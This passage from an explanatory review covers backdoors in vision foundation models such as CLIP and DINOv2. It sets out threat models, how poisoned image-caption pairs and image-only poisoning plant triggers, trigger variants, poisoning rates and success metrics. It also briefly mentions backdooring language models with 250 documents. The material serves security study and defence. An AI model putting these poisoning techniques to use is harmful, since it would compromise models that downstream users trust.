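# Backdoors in pre-trained foundation models: the risks of third-party downloads and the defences during pre-training

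## What are pre-trained foundation models and backdoors?

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that one organisation trains on broad data and many others adapt to their own tasks. In computer vision, it is usually an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images that the encoder treats as similar get similar embeddings. OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 are widely used encoders.

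A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works normally, so its user has little reason to suspect anything. A backdoor in an encoder matters more than one in a single application, because everything built on the encoder may inherit it. In the lecture *Big Security Issues of Big Foundation Models*, Gong (2023) likened foundation models to operating systems and called an insecure foundation model a single point of failure.

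### Why people download encoders

The main reason is that most users can't afford pre-training, the long first round of training on broad data. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images, and one of the larger versions took 18 days on 592 graphics processors, or roughly 256,000 processor-hours. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) put the training of their largest successor to DINOv2 at 61,440 processor-hours on newer hardware, and the whole project, including experiments, at about nine million. Anyone starting from scratch would have to pay for much of that experimentation as well as the final run.

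Adapting a finished encoder takes very little data and computing time by comparison. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) set out to build a classifier for British wildlife that could tell red squirrels from grey ones, which the existing European model, DeepFaune, does not do. One training run used 4,270 cropped photographs, about 150 per class, and took about 22 minutes on a single processor. On images from other sites and cameras, the resulting model was about as accurate as one trained on ten times the data. Of the factors Fergus varied, switching to a newer base model that other people had trained brought the largest like-for-like gain on the main test set.

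Meta trained DINOv2, a consortium of more than fifty French partners built DeepFaune on it, and Fergus fine-tuned DeepFaune. Conservation groups can now download Fergus's version and drop the file into an application's model folder. Each later model starts from the previous model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets, and keeps anything hidden in them that further training has not removed.

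### Three ways to use an encoder

A downstream task is the job for which a user adapts the encoder, such as reading traffic signs. The method that takes the least compute leaves the encoder frozen. The user runs labelled images through it, stores the embeddings, and trains a small classifier that maps embeddings to labels. Researchers call this a linear probe when the classifier is a single linear layer, and they use it as their standard test of an encoder's quality. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) reports a linear-probe accuracy of 86.5% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories.

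Zero-shot classification needs no labelled images, but it needs a model like CLIP that has a text encoder as well as an image encoder. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and the text encoder turns each description into an embedding. The model assigns a new image to the class whose text embedding is closest to the image embedding. CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training examples.

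In full fine-tuning, the user trains both the encoder and the new classifier on labelled data from the task. This changes weights throughout the network, so it may disturb a backdoor, whereas the other two uses leave the attacker's weights unchanged. For a good encoder, the gain in accuracy can be small. Full fine-tuning raised DINOv2's accuracy from 86.5% to 88.5%. Oquab and colleagues describe it as optional, and many users will reasonably skip it.

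### How pre-training works

All the encoders discussed here are pre-trained with self-supervision, which means the training signal comes from the data itself, not from human labels. There are several ways to get this signal, and the choice affects how an attacker can plant a backdoor, because poisoned data influences the encoder only through the training objective.

**Matching two views of an image.** Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a method called SimCLR. It takes a batch of N images and makes two altered copies, or views, of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The network then has to identify, for each view, which of the other 2N − 1 views came from the same image. This is contrastive learning: training that pulls matching pairs of embeddings together and pushes the rest apart.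 For a matching pair i and j the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbf{1}_{[k \neq i]} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here z_i and z_j are the network's outputs for the two views. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Differences in similarity count more when the temperature τ is smaller. The numerator measures how alike the two matching views are. The denominator adds up the same measure for view i against every other view in the batch, including its partner, and the symbol **1** leaves out the comparison of i with itself. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, and one can read it as the probability of picking the right partner. Its negative logarithm is near zero when that probability is close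 to 1 and grows as the probability shrinks.

Suppose a batch has two images, and therefore four views, and τ is 0.5. View i has similarity 0.9 with its partner and 0.2 and 0.1 with the two views of the other image. The fraction is then 6.05 / (6.05 + 1.49 + 1.22), about 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the similarity to the partner falls to 0.3, the fraction drops to 0.40 and the loss rises to 0.91. Real batches are far larger. With 8,192 images, each view has 16,382 wrong candidates.

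Strictly, z is the output of the projection head, a small network on top of the encoder during training. Chen and colleagues then discard this head and keep the encoder.

They also noticed that two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour without recognising anything in the picture. The colour distortion is there to remove this shortcut. Such shortcuts are relevant to backdoors because the loss doesn't favour meaningful features over accidental ones, so the network can learn to use any pattern that makes the matching easier.

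**Matching images and captions.** CLIP applies the same idea to pairs that people on the web have already made. A batch holds N images with their N captions. The image encoder produces embeddings u_1 to u_N, the text encoder produces v_1 to v_N, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_j)/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_j,v_i)/\tau)}\right]$$

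The left-hand logarithm measures how well the model picks the right caption for image i from all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand one measures how well it picks the right image for caption i. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs and learned the temperature during training too. The caption largely replaces the label used in ordinary supervised training, and it comes from whoever published the web page.

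**Copying a teacher.** DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) presented in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, has no wrong candidates to push away. It runs two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher. The teacher receives only large crops of an image, while the student receives those and small crops as well. Each network outputs a probability distribution over a long list of categories that have no names and no fixed meaning. For each pair of different crops, the loss is

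$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_k p_t^{(k)} \log p_s^{(k)}$$

where p_t is the teacher's distribution and p_s the student's. The loss is low when the student, given a corner of the picture, gives the answer that the teacher gave for most of it. Only the student learns by this loss. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's: after each step they become λ times their old value plus (1 − λ) times the student's, with λ starting at 0.996 and rising to 1.

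This can fail if both networks produce the same output for every image, which would make the loss low but the encoder useless. To prevent this, Caron and colleagues subtract a running average from the teacher's output, so that no single category dominates, and sharpen the distribution, so that it does not become uniform.

DINOv2 keeps this loss and adds a second one for patches, the small squares into which the network divides an image. The training code hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher, and the student is trained to match the teacher's output for the hidden patches. Oquab and colleagues trained on 142 million images selected from curated collections and a web crawl. They trained only the largest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, this way at full scale, and trained the smaller ones to imitate it.

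*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the masked autoencoder, or MAE, which hides a random 75% of an image's patches and passes the rest through the encoder. A small second network, the decoder, then predicts the pixels of the hidden patches. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixels, calculated only on the hidden patches. The decoder is discarded after training. MAE does not compare views, and nothing in its loss pulls the embedding of one image towards that of another.

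MAE encoders also gain more from fine-tuning than DINOv2 does. The standard MAE model of He and colleagues scored 73.5% on ImageNet with a linear probe and 84.9% with full fine-tuning. The eleven-point gap, compared with two points for DINOv2, gives users a strong reason to fine-tune. A backdoor in an MAE encoder would therefore usually have to survive retraining of the whole network, while one in CLIP or DINOv2 often would not have to.

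### What a backdoor does, and how to measure it

In *BadNets*, an early account of the problem, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pointed out that users who outsource training to a cloud service, or who start from a downloaded model, have to trust whoever did the training. Their example was a street-sign classifier that read stop signs as speed limits when the sign carried a special sticker. The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the answer the attacker wants for every input with the trigger.

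*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes later attacks with triggers that people can hardly see, and one in which a separate model generates the trigger.

Two numbers describe how well an attack works. The first is clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs, without the trigger, that the classifier gets right. An attacker wants it to be no lower than that of a model without a backdoor. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes an attack that alters an already trained encoder, and compares traffic-sign classifiers built on the encoder before and after the alteration. Clean accuracy was 81.84% with the clean encoder and 82.27% with the backdoored one, so a user choosing by accuracy would have picked the backdoored encoder.

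The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. It can overstate a backdoor's effect if some of the test images already belong to that class. Suppose the trigger is added to 1,000 photographs of traffic signs, 300 of which show the target class, "60 mi/h". A classifier with no backdoor labels 270 of those 300 correctly and mistakes 14 of the other 700 for "60 mi/h". Over all 1,000 images, the attack success rate is 28.4%. Over the 700 that show other signs, it is 2%, which is just the classifier's ordinary error. If the classifier does have a backdoor that makes it label 350 of the 700 as "60 mi/h", and it still labels 270 of the 300 correctly, the rate is 62% over all the images and 50% over the 700.

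This inflation occurs in real experiments. Jia and colleagues put their trigger on photographs of house numbers and chose the digit "one" as the target. A classifier built on a clean encoder labelled 37.53% of the triggered images "one", because that is the most common digit in the set. With a backdoored encoder, the rate was 99.14%. The inflation hardly matters at 99%, but it matters a good deal when judging a defence. A defence that cut the rate to 38% would have removed the backdoor entirely, but someone who saw only that figure might think a third of the backdoor's effect remained. Excluding images of the target class from the measurement corrects most of this. The clean model's rate is still worth reporting, since a weak classifier will also mistake other digits for the most common one.

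### What a backdoor is not

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, typically by adding faint noise, so that a model without a backdoor misclassifies it. *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) distinguishes adversarial examples, which require interference only when the model is in use, from backdoors, which an attacker must also plant during training before adding the trigger to an input. Running the same altered images through a model that the attacker never touched is a practical way to tell them apart. In the traffic-sign experiment, the trigger was a white square in the corner of the image. With the backdoored encoder, 98.64% of triggered images were classified as the target class, compared with 2.79% with the clean encoder, so the effect came from the backdoored model rather than the square itself.

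Targeted poisoning of a single input also corrupts the training data, but it involves no trigger. The attacker picks one photograph in advance, say of a certain stop sign, and arranges for the trained model to misread only that photograph, which does not need to be altered later. Gong reports such an attack on SimCLR-style pre-training in which the attacker controlled 1% of the data. In an experiment with ten trials, it succeeded at rates of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 on three downstream tasks. These rates are not directly comparable with the backdoor success rates above, because they measure the share of attempts that succeeded, each with one chosen photograph, while a backdoor's success rate measures the share of many test images that one model gets wrong.

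Malicious code inside a model file is a separate threat from a backdoor. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can carry instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file. Those instructions might steal passwords or install other software, and they can do this without changing the model's predictions. Scanning the file, or using a format that stores only numbers, removes much of this danger. Neither measure helps against a backdoor, because it is stored in the values of the model's weights, which are themselves numbers.

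### Who might plant one

Three attackers will come up throughout, and they differ mainly in what they can touch.

The outsider has no access to the model or to the people who train it, but can carry out data poisoning by publishing images, or images with captions, where a crawler will pick them up. This is possible because the training sets are very large and come from open sources. OpenAI collected CLIP's pairs from public sources on the internet, and Siméoni and colleagues drew most of their images from a pool of about 17 billion in public Instagram posts. The outsider controls only a small share of the examples, called the poisoning rate, and relies on the provider's own training procedure to create the backdoor from them. The provider is honest and may release the backdoored model in good faith.

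A dishonest provider trains the model and controls the data, the loss, the final weights, and what it publishes about them. It can edit the model directly, so it doesn't need to hide poisoned images among millions of others. An employee acting alone or an intruder on the training servers has much the same powers, even if the organisation itself means no harm.

The third party takes a clean model that someone else has released, alters it, and publishes the altered copy, for instance on GitHub, a code-sharing site. This attacker does not pay for pre-training and may not have the original training data. The attack works only if people download the altered copy. Jia and colleagues, who consider both the dishonest provider and the third party, state that their attack applies only to users who take an encoder from an untrusted source. The outsider's attack can also reach users who download the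 official release, because that release already contains the poison.

All three could attack the wildlife chain. An outsider could target the web images used to train DINOv2, and a third party could post an altered copy of any model in the chain. The chain has more than one provider, because Fergus uses DeepFaune and also provides the British version to the groups who download it.

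## How do poisoned image-caption pairs plant a backdoor in CLIP?

An outsider can backdoor CLIP only through its training pairs. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to show that poisoning these pairs is enough. They put a small checkerboard patch on unrelated photographs, gave each one a caption about the target class, and added about 300 of these pairs to a training set of 3 million. The backdoor worked about half the time. Later researchers have raised the success rate close to 100%, mostly with variations on the same method.

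### How the attack works

Suppose the target class is "basketball". The attacker needs captions about basketball, and Carlini and Terzis got theirs by searching the training set for captions containing the word. This crude search returns suitable captions, such as "basketball point guard attempts a dunk against sports team", but also one about a hoop with no net on the side of a house. Most of the results are suitable, which was enough for the attack. An attacker could instead copy the standard list of 80 phrases, such as "a photo of a basketball", that zero-shot classifiers built on CLIP commonly use. Carlini and Terzis left these phrases out of the backdoor experiments to avoid assuming that the attacker knows the user's wording.

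The attacker then takes a different photograph for each caption and adds the patch. The poisoned set is

$$\mathcal{P} = \{(x_i \oplus b,\; c_i)\}$$

where x_i is an ordinary photograph, b is the patch, ⊕ means laying the patch over the photograph, and c_i is a caption about the target class.

CLIP's training code handles these pairs like any others. Take the half of the loss that measures how well the model picks the right caption for image i. Leaving aside the scaling of embeddings to a common length, a training step pushes the image embedding u_i in the direction

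$$v_i - \sum_j p_{ij}\, v_j$$

where v_j is the embedding of caption j and p_ij is the probability that the model currently gives to caption j for image i. So the image moves towards its own caption and away from the captions that the model wrongly prefers. A model that has begun to recognise dogs gives the basketball caption almost no chance of belonging to a patched photograph of a dog, and the pull is therefore strong. It fades as the model learns the pair.

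All 300 poisoned photographs share the patch, which clean photographs rarely contain. An encoder that moves any image with the patch towards "basketball" therefore lowers the loss on every poisoned pair and hardly raises it on other pairs. Treating the particular dog in this pair as a basketball would help with only one of the 300 pairs, and it would raise the loss on clean photographs of similar dogs.

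With 1,024 pairs in a batch, only about one batch in ten contains a poisoned pair. But Carlini and Terzis made 30 passes through the data, so training used the poisoned pairs about 9,000 times in all.

### Why the image encoder changes

In ordinary supervised training, the label is fixed and only the network's representation of the image can change. CLIP trains two encoders, so it can align a mismatched pair either by moving the patched photograph's embedding towards the caption's or by moving the caption's embedding towards the photograph's. Moving the caption's embedding doesn't help this attacker, because the trigger will later appear in an image.

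The attacker varies the captions so that training changes the embeddings of patched images rather than those of the captions. If all 300 poisoned pairs had the same caption, training could lower the loss by moving that caption's embedding. With many different captions, it would have to move all their embeddings. This would probably raise the loss on clean pairs, because the poisoned captions share words with the captions of real basketball pictures. Moving the embedding of patched images works for every caption. Carlini and Terzis offer this as an argument about which solution is simpler for the model to learn.

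In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) later reproduced the attack, tested it on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, and then paired each poisoned encoder with a clean one. The poisoned image encoder with a clean text encoder assigned 99.99% of triggered images to the target class. A clean image encoder with the poisoned text encoder assigned 9.94% to it, about the same as two clean encoders and about what one would expect, since a tenth of the test images belong to that class. The backdoor was therefore in the image encoder. They started from OpenAI's finished weights, so the result strictly concerns poisoning during further training.

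*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) examines the image encoder of a larger model, ViT-L/14, after fine-tuning on poisoned labelled images. The encoder's attention heads combine information from different parts of an image. The patch changed which concepts these heads responded to, but it had very little effect on those concepts in an encoder fine-tuned on clean images.

### The 2021 measurements

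Carlini and Terzis used an open-source version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, an older type of network than the transformers in most current encoders. Their main training set was Conceptual Captions, which has 3 million captioned images from the web. Each model took about 100 processor-hours to train. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one.

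The first experiments tested targeted poisoning, which pairs one chosen photograph with several captions about the wrong class. With three such pairs among the 3 million training pairs, the model assigned the photograph to the attacker's class, one of 1,000, in about 40% of trials. With 15 poisoned pairs in a second dataset of 15 million images, the attack succeeded in about 20% of trials.

The backdoor experiments used between 150 and 1,500 poisoned pairs. Each model could contain several targeted poisons but only one backdoor, so the experiments required training 32 models at each setting. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time against zero-shot classifiers.

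The embeddings show what had happened. Two random photographs normally have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in this model. With the patch on both, the average rose to 0.78. Since these experiments had already used roughly 10,000 processor-hours, Carlini and Terzis switched to a cheaper measure based on this similarity, which needed only eight models per setting:

$$z = \frac{\text{mean similarity with the patch} - \text{mean similarity without it}}{\text{standard deviation of similarity without it}}$$

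The paper's printed formula has the variance in the denominator, but its reported scores make sense only with the standard deviation. A rise in similarity from 0.1 to 0.78 gives a score of about 5. The score is a reasonable proxy for attack success because a classifier is more likely to give two images the same label when their embeddings are more similar, although the score does not show which label that is.

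They then varied the attack in several ways:

- **Patch size.** The images were 224 pixels square. A patch of 2 × 2 pixels did not work, one of 4 × 4 did, and 16 × 16 worked better still, while covering only half a percent of the image. Going up to 32 × 32 brought no further gain.
- **Patch position.** With 75 poisoned pairs, a patch always in the top left corner scored 2.5 and a randomly placed one scored near zero. Above about 300 pairs this reversed. Random placement gave a much stronger backdoor, and the patch then worked wherever it appeared in a test image.
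- **Model size.** Models with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor. With 5 million the score was sometimes 0.3 and sometimes 5.4, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9.
- **Amount of clean data.** The effect of 300 poisoned pairs was nearly the same whether the training set had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, it held up to a million pairs and weakened at 2 and 3 million.

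### Why so few poisoned pairs are enough

Carlini and Terzis compared their 0.01% poisoning rate with the roughly 1% that earlier backdoor attacks on models trained with labelled data needed. Some of this hundredfold gap probably arises because web datasets are much larger. If an attack needs 300 poisoned pairs regardless of dataset size, the poisoning rate is 0.6% in a set of 50,000 and 0.01% in a set of 3 million.

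Experiments on language models give some support for this at a larger scale. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce garbled text, which is a simpler goal than making them give a chosen wrong answer. The drop that Carlini and Terzis saw with 75 pairs also suggests that the required number may not always stay constant.

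The attacker's control over the caption also helps. The 1% figure comes from clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images must keep correct labels so that a human reviewer notices nothing. Nobody reviews CLIP's captions by hand, so the attacker can write whatever suits the attack. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage by adding the patch only to images whose captions already mentioned the target. They poisoned 0.07% of the data instead of 0.01%, and the attack succeeded 95% of the time on a ResNet-50. Caption control therefore can't explain the whole gap between 1% and 0.01%.

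Carlini and Terzis also pointed to overfitting. Contrastive models show a larger gap between training and test performance than supervised ones, which suggests that they memorise more individual examples. This is plausible, but Carlini and Terzis compared their rates with figures from earlier papers. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train a supervised classifier and a CLIP model on the same images with the same number of poisons.

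Ordinary repetition can have a similar effect without any attacker. Huang and colleagues found 798 near-identical images in Conceptual Captions, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They searched for a pattern that would pull any image towards that caption, and found one that worked on 92% of ImageNet test images in their own model. In a publicly released model trained on a related dataset, the rate was 99%. The same search for "great white shark" produced patterns that worked on only 45% and 13% of images in the two models. The comparison somewhat favours the cake, because its search started from a real cake picture and the shark search started from random values. Still, 798 copies of one caption seem to have been enough, so varied captions may help an attacker without being strictly necessary.

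### Larger models and less visible triggers

A checkerboard is easy to spot, but *CleanCLIP* (2023) reports that the 2021 recipe works equally well with subtler triggers, including a faint overlaid picture and a slight warping of the image. Huang and colleagues, who trained their models from scratch, found less consistent results. The table gives their zero-shot attack success rates in percent. CC12M is a web dataset of about 12 million pairs, RedCaps comes from Reddit, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

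| Trigger | Share poisoned | ResNet-50, Conceptual Captions | ViT-B/16, Conceptual Captions | ResNet-50, CC12M | ResNet-50, RedCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 0.01% (ViT: 0.1%) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 96.9 |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 0.07% | 95.0 | 19.0 | 91.5 | 94.9 |
| Colour filter | 0.1% | 78.7 | 41.4 | 99.3 | 85.4 |
| Slight warping | 0.1% | 83.8 | 12.2 | 92.3 | 35.8 |
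| Faint overlaid picture | 0.1% | 75.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 98.3 |
| Faint wave pattern | 0.1% | 67.3 | 82.9 | 61.7 | 97.9 |

With the plain patch, the attack had a 100% success rate, compared with about 50% for Carlini and Terzis, and it used only about 230 poisoned pairs because many links in the dataset had expired. The captions may account for part of the difference, since Huang and colleagues used templates such as "a photo of a banana", which closely match the phrases in the zero-shot test. They also trained with a different optimiser and a higher learning rate.

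The subtler triggers needed about ten times as many poisoned pairs, and some did badly on the transformer, where warping fell from 84% to 12%. Even the plain patch is listed with a poisoning rate of 0.1% for the transformer. Huang and colleagues searched for the lowest rate that worked, so 0.01% was presumably too low. This conflicts with the 2021 finding that larger models are easier to backdoor, or at least shows that the type of network also matters. It would be rash to conclude that transformers are safer, because the computing time Huang and colleagues report works out at one model per combination, and their transformer reached only about 15% clean accuracy on ImageNet.

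When more of the training data is poisoned, less visible triggers become fairly reliable. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.5% of Conceptual Captions, fifty times the 2021 rate, and tested nine attacks on a ResNet-50 CLIP. Warping succeeded 99% of the time and the faint overlay 100%, but a hidden pattern that differs from image to image succeeded only 50% of the time.

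For larger encoders, the evidence comes mostly from fine-tuning. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) describes backdooring the ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 versions of CLIP by further training finished models on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. This confirms that larger CLIP models can acquire such a backdoor, but not how many poisoned pairs an outsider would need to plant one during pre-training. OpenAI used 400 million pairs, while the largest of the from-scratch backdoor experiments above used about 12 million.

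### When the zero-shot classifier has the backdoor and the linear probe does not

Carlini and Terzis also trained linear probes on the poisoned models' embeddings. In targeted poisoning, the probe misclassified the chosen photograph whenever the zero-shot classifier did. With the patch backdoor, the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable when the probe was not. They had no explanation for this difference.

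Later work has found the same effect, and it can be very large. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The checkerboard patch succeeded on 97% of images in zero-shot classification, but on only 0.19% with a linear probe for ImageNet. The success rate for warping fell from 98% to zero.

One possible reason is that the two classifiers identify bananas differently. The zero-shot classifier compares images with the text embedding of "banana", and the poisoned captions pull patched images towards that embedding. A linear probe doesn't use the text encoder and instead learns its boundary for "banana" from clean photographs of bananas. A patched image may therefore lie nearest to the text embedding without lying among the photographs. This is at best part of the answer, because it doesn't explain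 why both classifiers failed in targeted poisoning.

Users cannot rely on a linear probe for protection either. Liang and colleagues also tested BadCLIP, an earlier attack that optimises the trigger to match the target concept, and it still succeeded 76% of the time with the ImageNet probe. Their BadCLIP++ reached 87%, although it also alters the training loss, which an outsider cannot do. Even the plain patch sometimes works. When Xiang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on frozen embeddings, it sent every triggered image to the target class. Liang and colleagues got only 0.05% for the plain patch, but both studies used ViT-B/32, so the encoder architecture is unlikely to be the cause of the difference. The studies used different downstream tasks, targets and poisoned training data, any of which could explain it.

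## How can a backdoor be learned from images without captions?

An attacker can poison labelled data with false labels and CLIP's training data with false captions. Image-only methods such as SimCLR and DINO use neither, so an outside attacker can only supply images. It isn't obvious how images alone could teach an encoder to associate a coloured square with Rottweilers.

Most methods that learn from images without captions train the model to match views of one image, so things that regularly appear in the same picture tend to get similar embeddings. An attacker can decide what appears together, for instance by pasting the trigger square onto photographs of real Rottweilers. The user supplies the label later, by training a classifier on clean, correctly labelled photographs, and unknowingly attaches the name "Rottweiler" to the square as well.

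### The first attack

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, tried this on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 1,300 training images per class. Their trigger was a small grid of random colours, enlarged to 50 × 50 pixels and pasted at a random position on photographs of the target class. They pre-trained an encoder on the poisoned set, then trained a linear probe on clean labelled images. They put the trigger on the test images and counted false positives, meaning images of other classes that the probe assigned to the target class. The test set has 4,950 images of other classes, so 495 false positives correspond to an attack success rate of 10%.

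They compared several pre-training methods. MoCo v2 is a contrastive method like SimCLR, except that it takes its wrong candidates from a long queue of earlier images. BYOL uses no wrong candidates. It trains a network on one view of an image to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself for the other view, much as DINO trains its student to match its teacher. Jigsaw and RotNet are older and do not match views. A Jigsaw network predicts the order of shuffled pieces of an image, and a RotNet network predicts how far the training code has rotated an image.

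The paper exists in two versions with quite different numbers. In the first, Saha and colleagues poisoned every training image of the target class, about 1% of the data, and trained the classifier on all the labels. In the revised version, they poisoned half of those images, or 0.5% of the data, and used only 1% of the labels. The table gives the average number of false positives over five combinations of target and trigger in the first version and ten in the revised version.

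| Pre-training method | First version, clean encoder | First version, backdoored | Revised version, clean encoder | Revised version, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 14 | 2,383 | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | 13 | 3,292 | 15 | 1,442 |
| Jigsaw | 40 | 29 | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | 34 | 35 | 49 | 63 |

(The first version prints lower averages for BYOL's backdoored encoders, and slightly different ones for Jigsaw and RotNet, because those averages leave out two of the five combinations. The table includes all five.)

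For MoCo v2, the success rate was 48% in the first version and 9% in the revised one. The lower figure is a better estimate of what an outsider could achieve, because an outsider could hardly poison every picture of a class. Both versions support the main finding that methods which match views acquire the backdoor, while the older methods, Jigsaw and RotNet, barely do. However, Jigsaw and RotNet are poor alternatives because their clean accuracy was only about 20% in the revised experiments, against 50% for MoCo v2 and 60% for BYOL.

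The number of false positives also depends heavily on the choice of target. With MoCo v2, the revised experiments gave 96 for "pickup truck" and 1,480 for "tabby cat". The attack had almost no effect at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, or about 65 images.

Saha and colleagues also poisoned all the Rottweiler pictures in the full 1,000-class ImageNet, 0.1% of the data. The classifier labelled 1,013 triggered test images as Rottweilers, up from 52 with a clean encoder. It labelled many others as similar breeds, such as Doberman and Staffordshire bull terrier. This would make sense if the attack moves triggered images into the dog region of the embedding space and the user's classifier then assigns them a breed. An outsider who can only supply images therefore has less control over the exact wrong answer than one who can also write captions.

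### Which crops teach the association

In the first version of their paper, Saha and colleagues explained the attack by random cropping. If one crop of a poisoned photograph contains the trigger and the other contains only the dog, training pulls the two embeddings together and so associates the trigger with the dog. Later papers often repeat this explanation, but the revised version includes an experiment that counts against it.

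For that experiment they added the trigger to only one of the two views, chosen at random. If the explanation were right, the attack should have worked at least as well as before. Instead the average number of false positives fell from 461 to 52, not far above the 23 of a clean encoder. The encoder might not have learned to recognise the trigger, so they also added images of random classes with the trigger in both views, but there were still only 47 false positives.

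Researchers now think the attack depends on pairs of crops that both contain the trigger, a square of fixed colours. The square looks much the same in both crops, so the encoder can easily match them by detecting it. Since only Rottweiler pictures have the square, the encoder learns to treat it as a feature of Rottweilers, strong enough to outweigh whatever else is in a test image.

I would be wrong to conclude from this that a trigger in one crop can never work.

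In a photograph of a Rottweiler with a square trigger on it, the crop that contains the trigger usually shows part of the dog too. The encoder can therefore match this crop to the other one by the dog and ignore the trigger. Several later attacks prevent this by keeping the dog out of the crop that contains the trigger, while others make sure that the trigger appears in both crops. The 2023 paper *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* calls the second approach "symmetric alignment".

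### Triggers that survive the alterations

A patch is a poor trigger because cropping can cut it off and colour distortion can change it. Li, Pang and colleagues, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, replaced it with a faint pattern over the whole image. Their attack, CTRL, separates an image's colour from its brightness, since people notice small changes in colour less than changes in brightness. It then converts the colour channels into frequencies, raises the strength of two of them, and converts the result back. This leaves a regular ripple of colour that appears in any crop. The attacker can use a weak ripple in the poisoned pictures, where it has to escape notice, and one twice as strong at test time.

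Li and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model. Suppose the embedding of a triggered image is a weighted mix of the embeddings of the clean image x and the trigger r, with weight α on the trigger. If a plus sign marks the second view, the similarity that training increases is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\right]$$

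The first term matches the dog with the dog and the second matches the trigger with the trigger. The bracketed term pulls the trigger and the dog towards each other, although no label or caption links them. Real encoders mix embeddings in this way only approximately.

The same algebra may help explain the one-view experiment. If only one view has the trigger, the similarity is (1 − α) f(x)·f(x⁺) + α f(r)·f(x⁺). The second term still links the trigger to the dog, but the encoder can do just as well by ignoring the trigger, which sets α to zero. When both views have the trigger, recognising it helps the encoder match them.

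Li and colleagues poisoned up to 1% of the data, using only pictures of the target class. In their main comparison, their attack, CTRL, succeeded on 62% to 85% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the pre-training method, and on 20% to 39% of ImageNet-100 images. The abstract reports a success rate of at least 99% on CIFAR-10, which is higher than any result in that comparison.

Even these rates depend on the training recipe. SimCLR uses blurring, which tends to wipe out a fine ripple, but Li and colleagues did not list it among their random alterations. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) reran CTRL on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The attack succeeded 11% to 22% of the time with blurring and 40% to 81% without it.

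Instead of guessing which trigger will survive, an attacker can search for one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, point out that cropping and blurring are not the only obstacles. Contrastive training also pushes different images apart. The poisoned Rottweiler pictures are different images that share a trigger, so an encoder that relies on the trigger makes them harder to separate. Their method looks for a trigger that holds up under this pressure too:

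$$\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{sim}\big(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\; f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\big)\right] \quad \text{with } \theta \text{ trained on the poisoned data}$$

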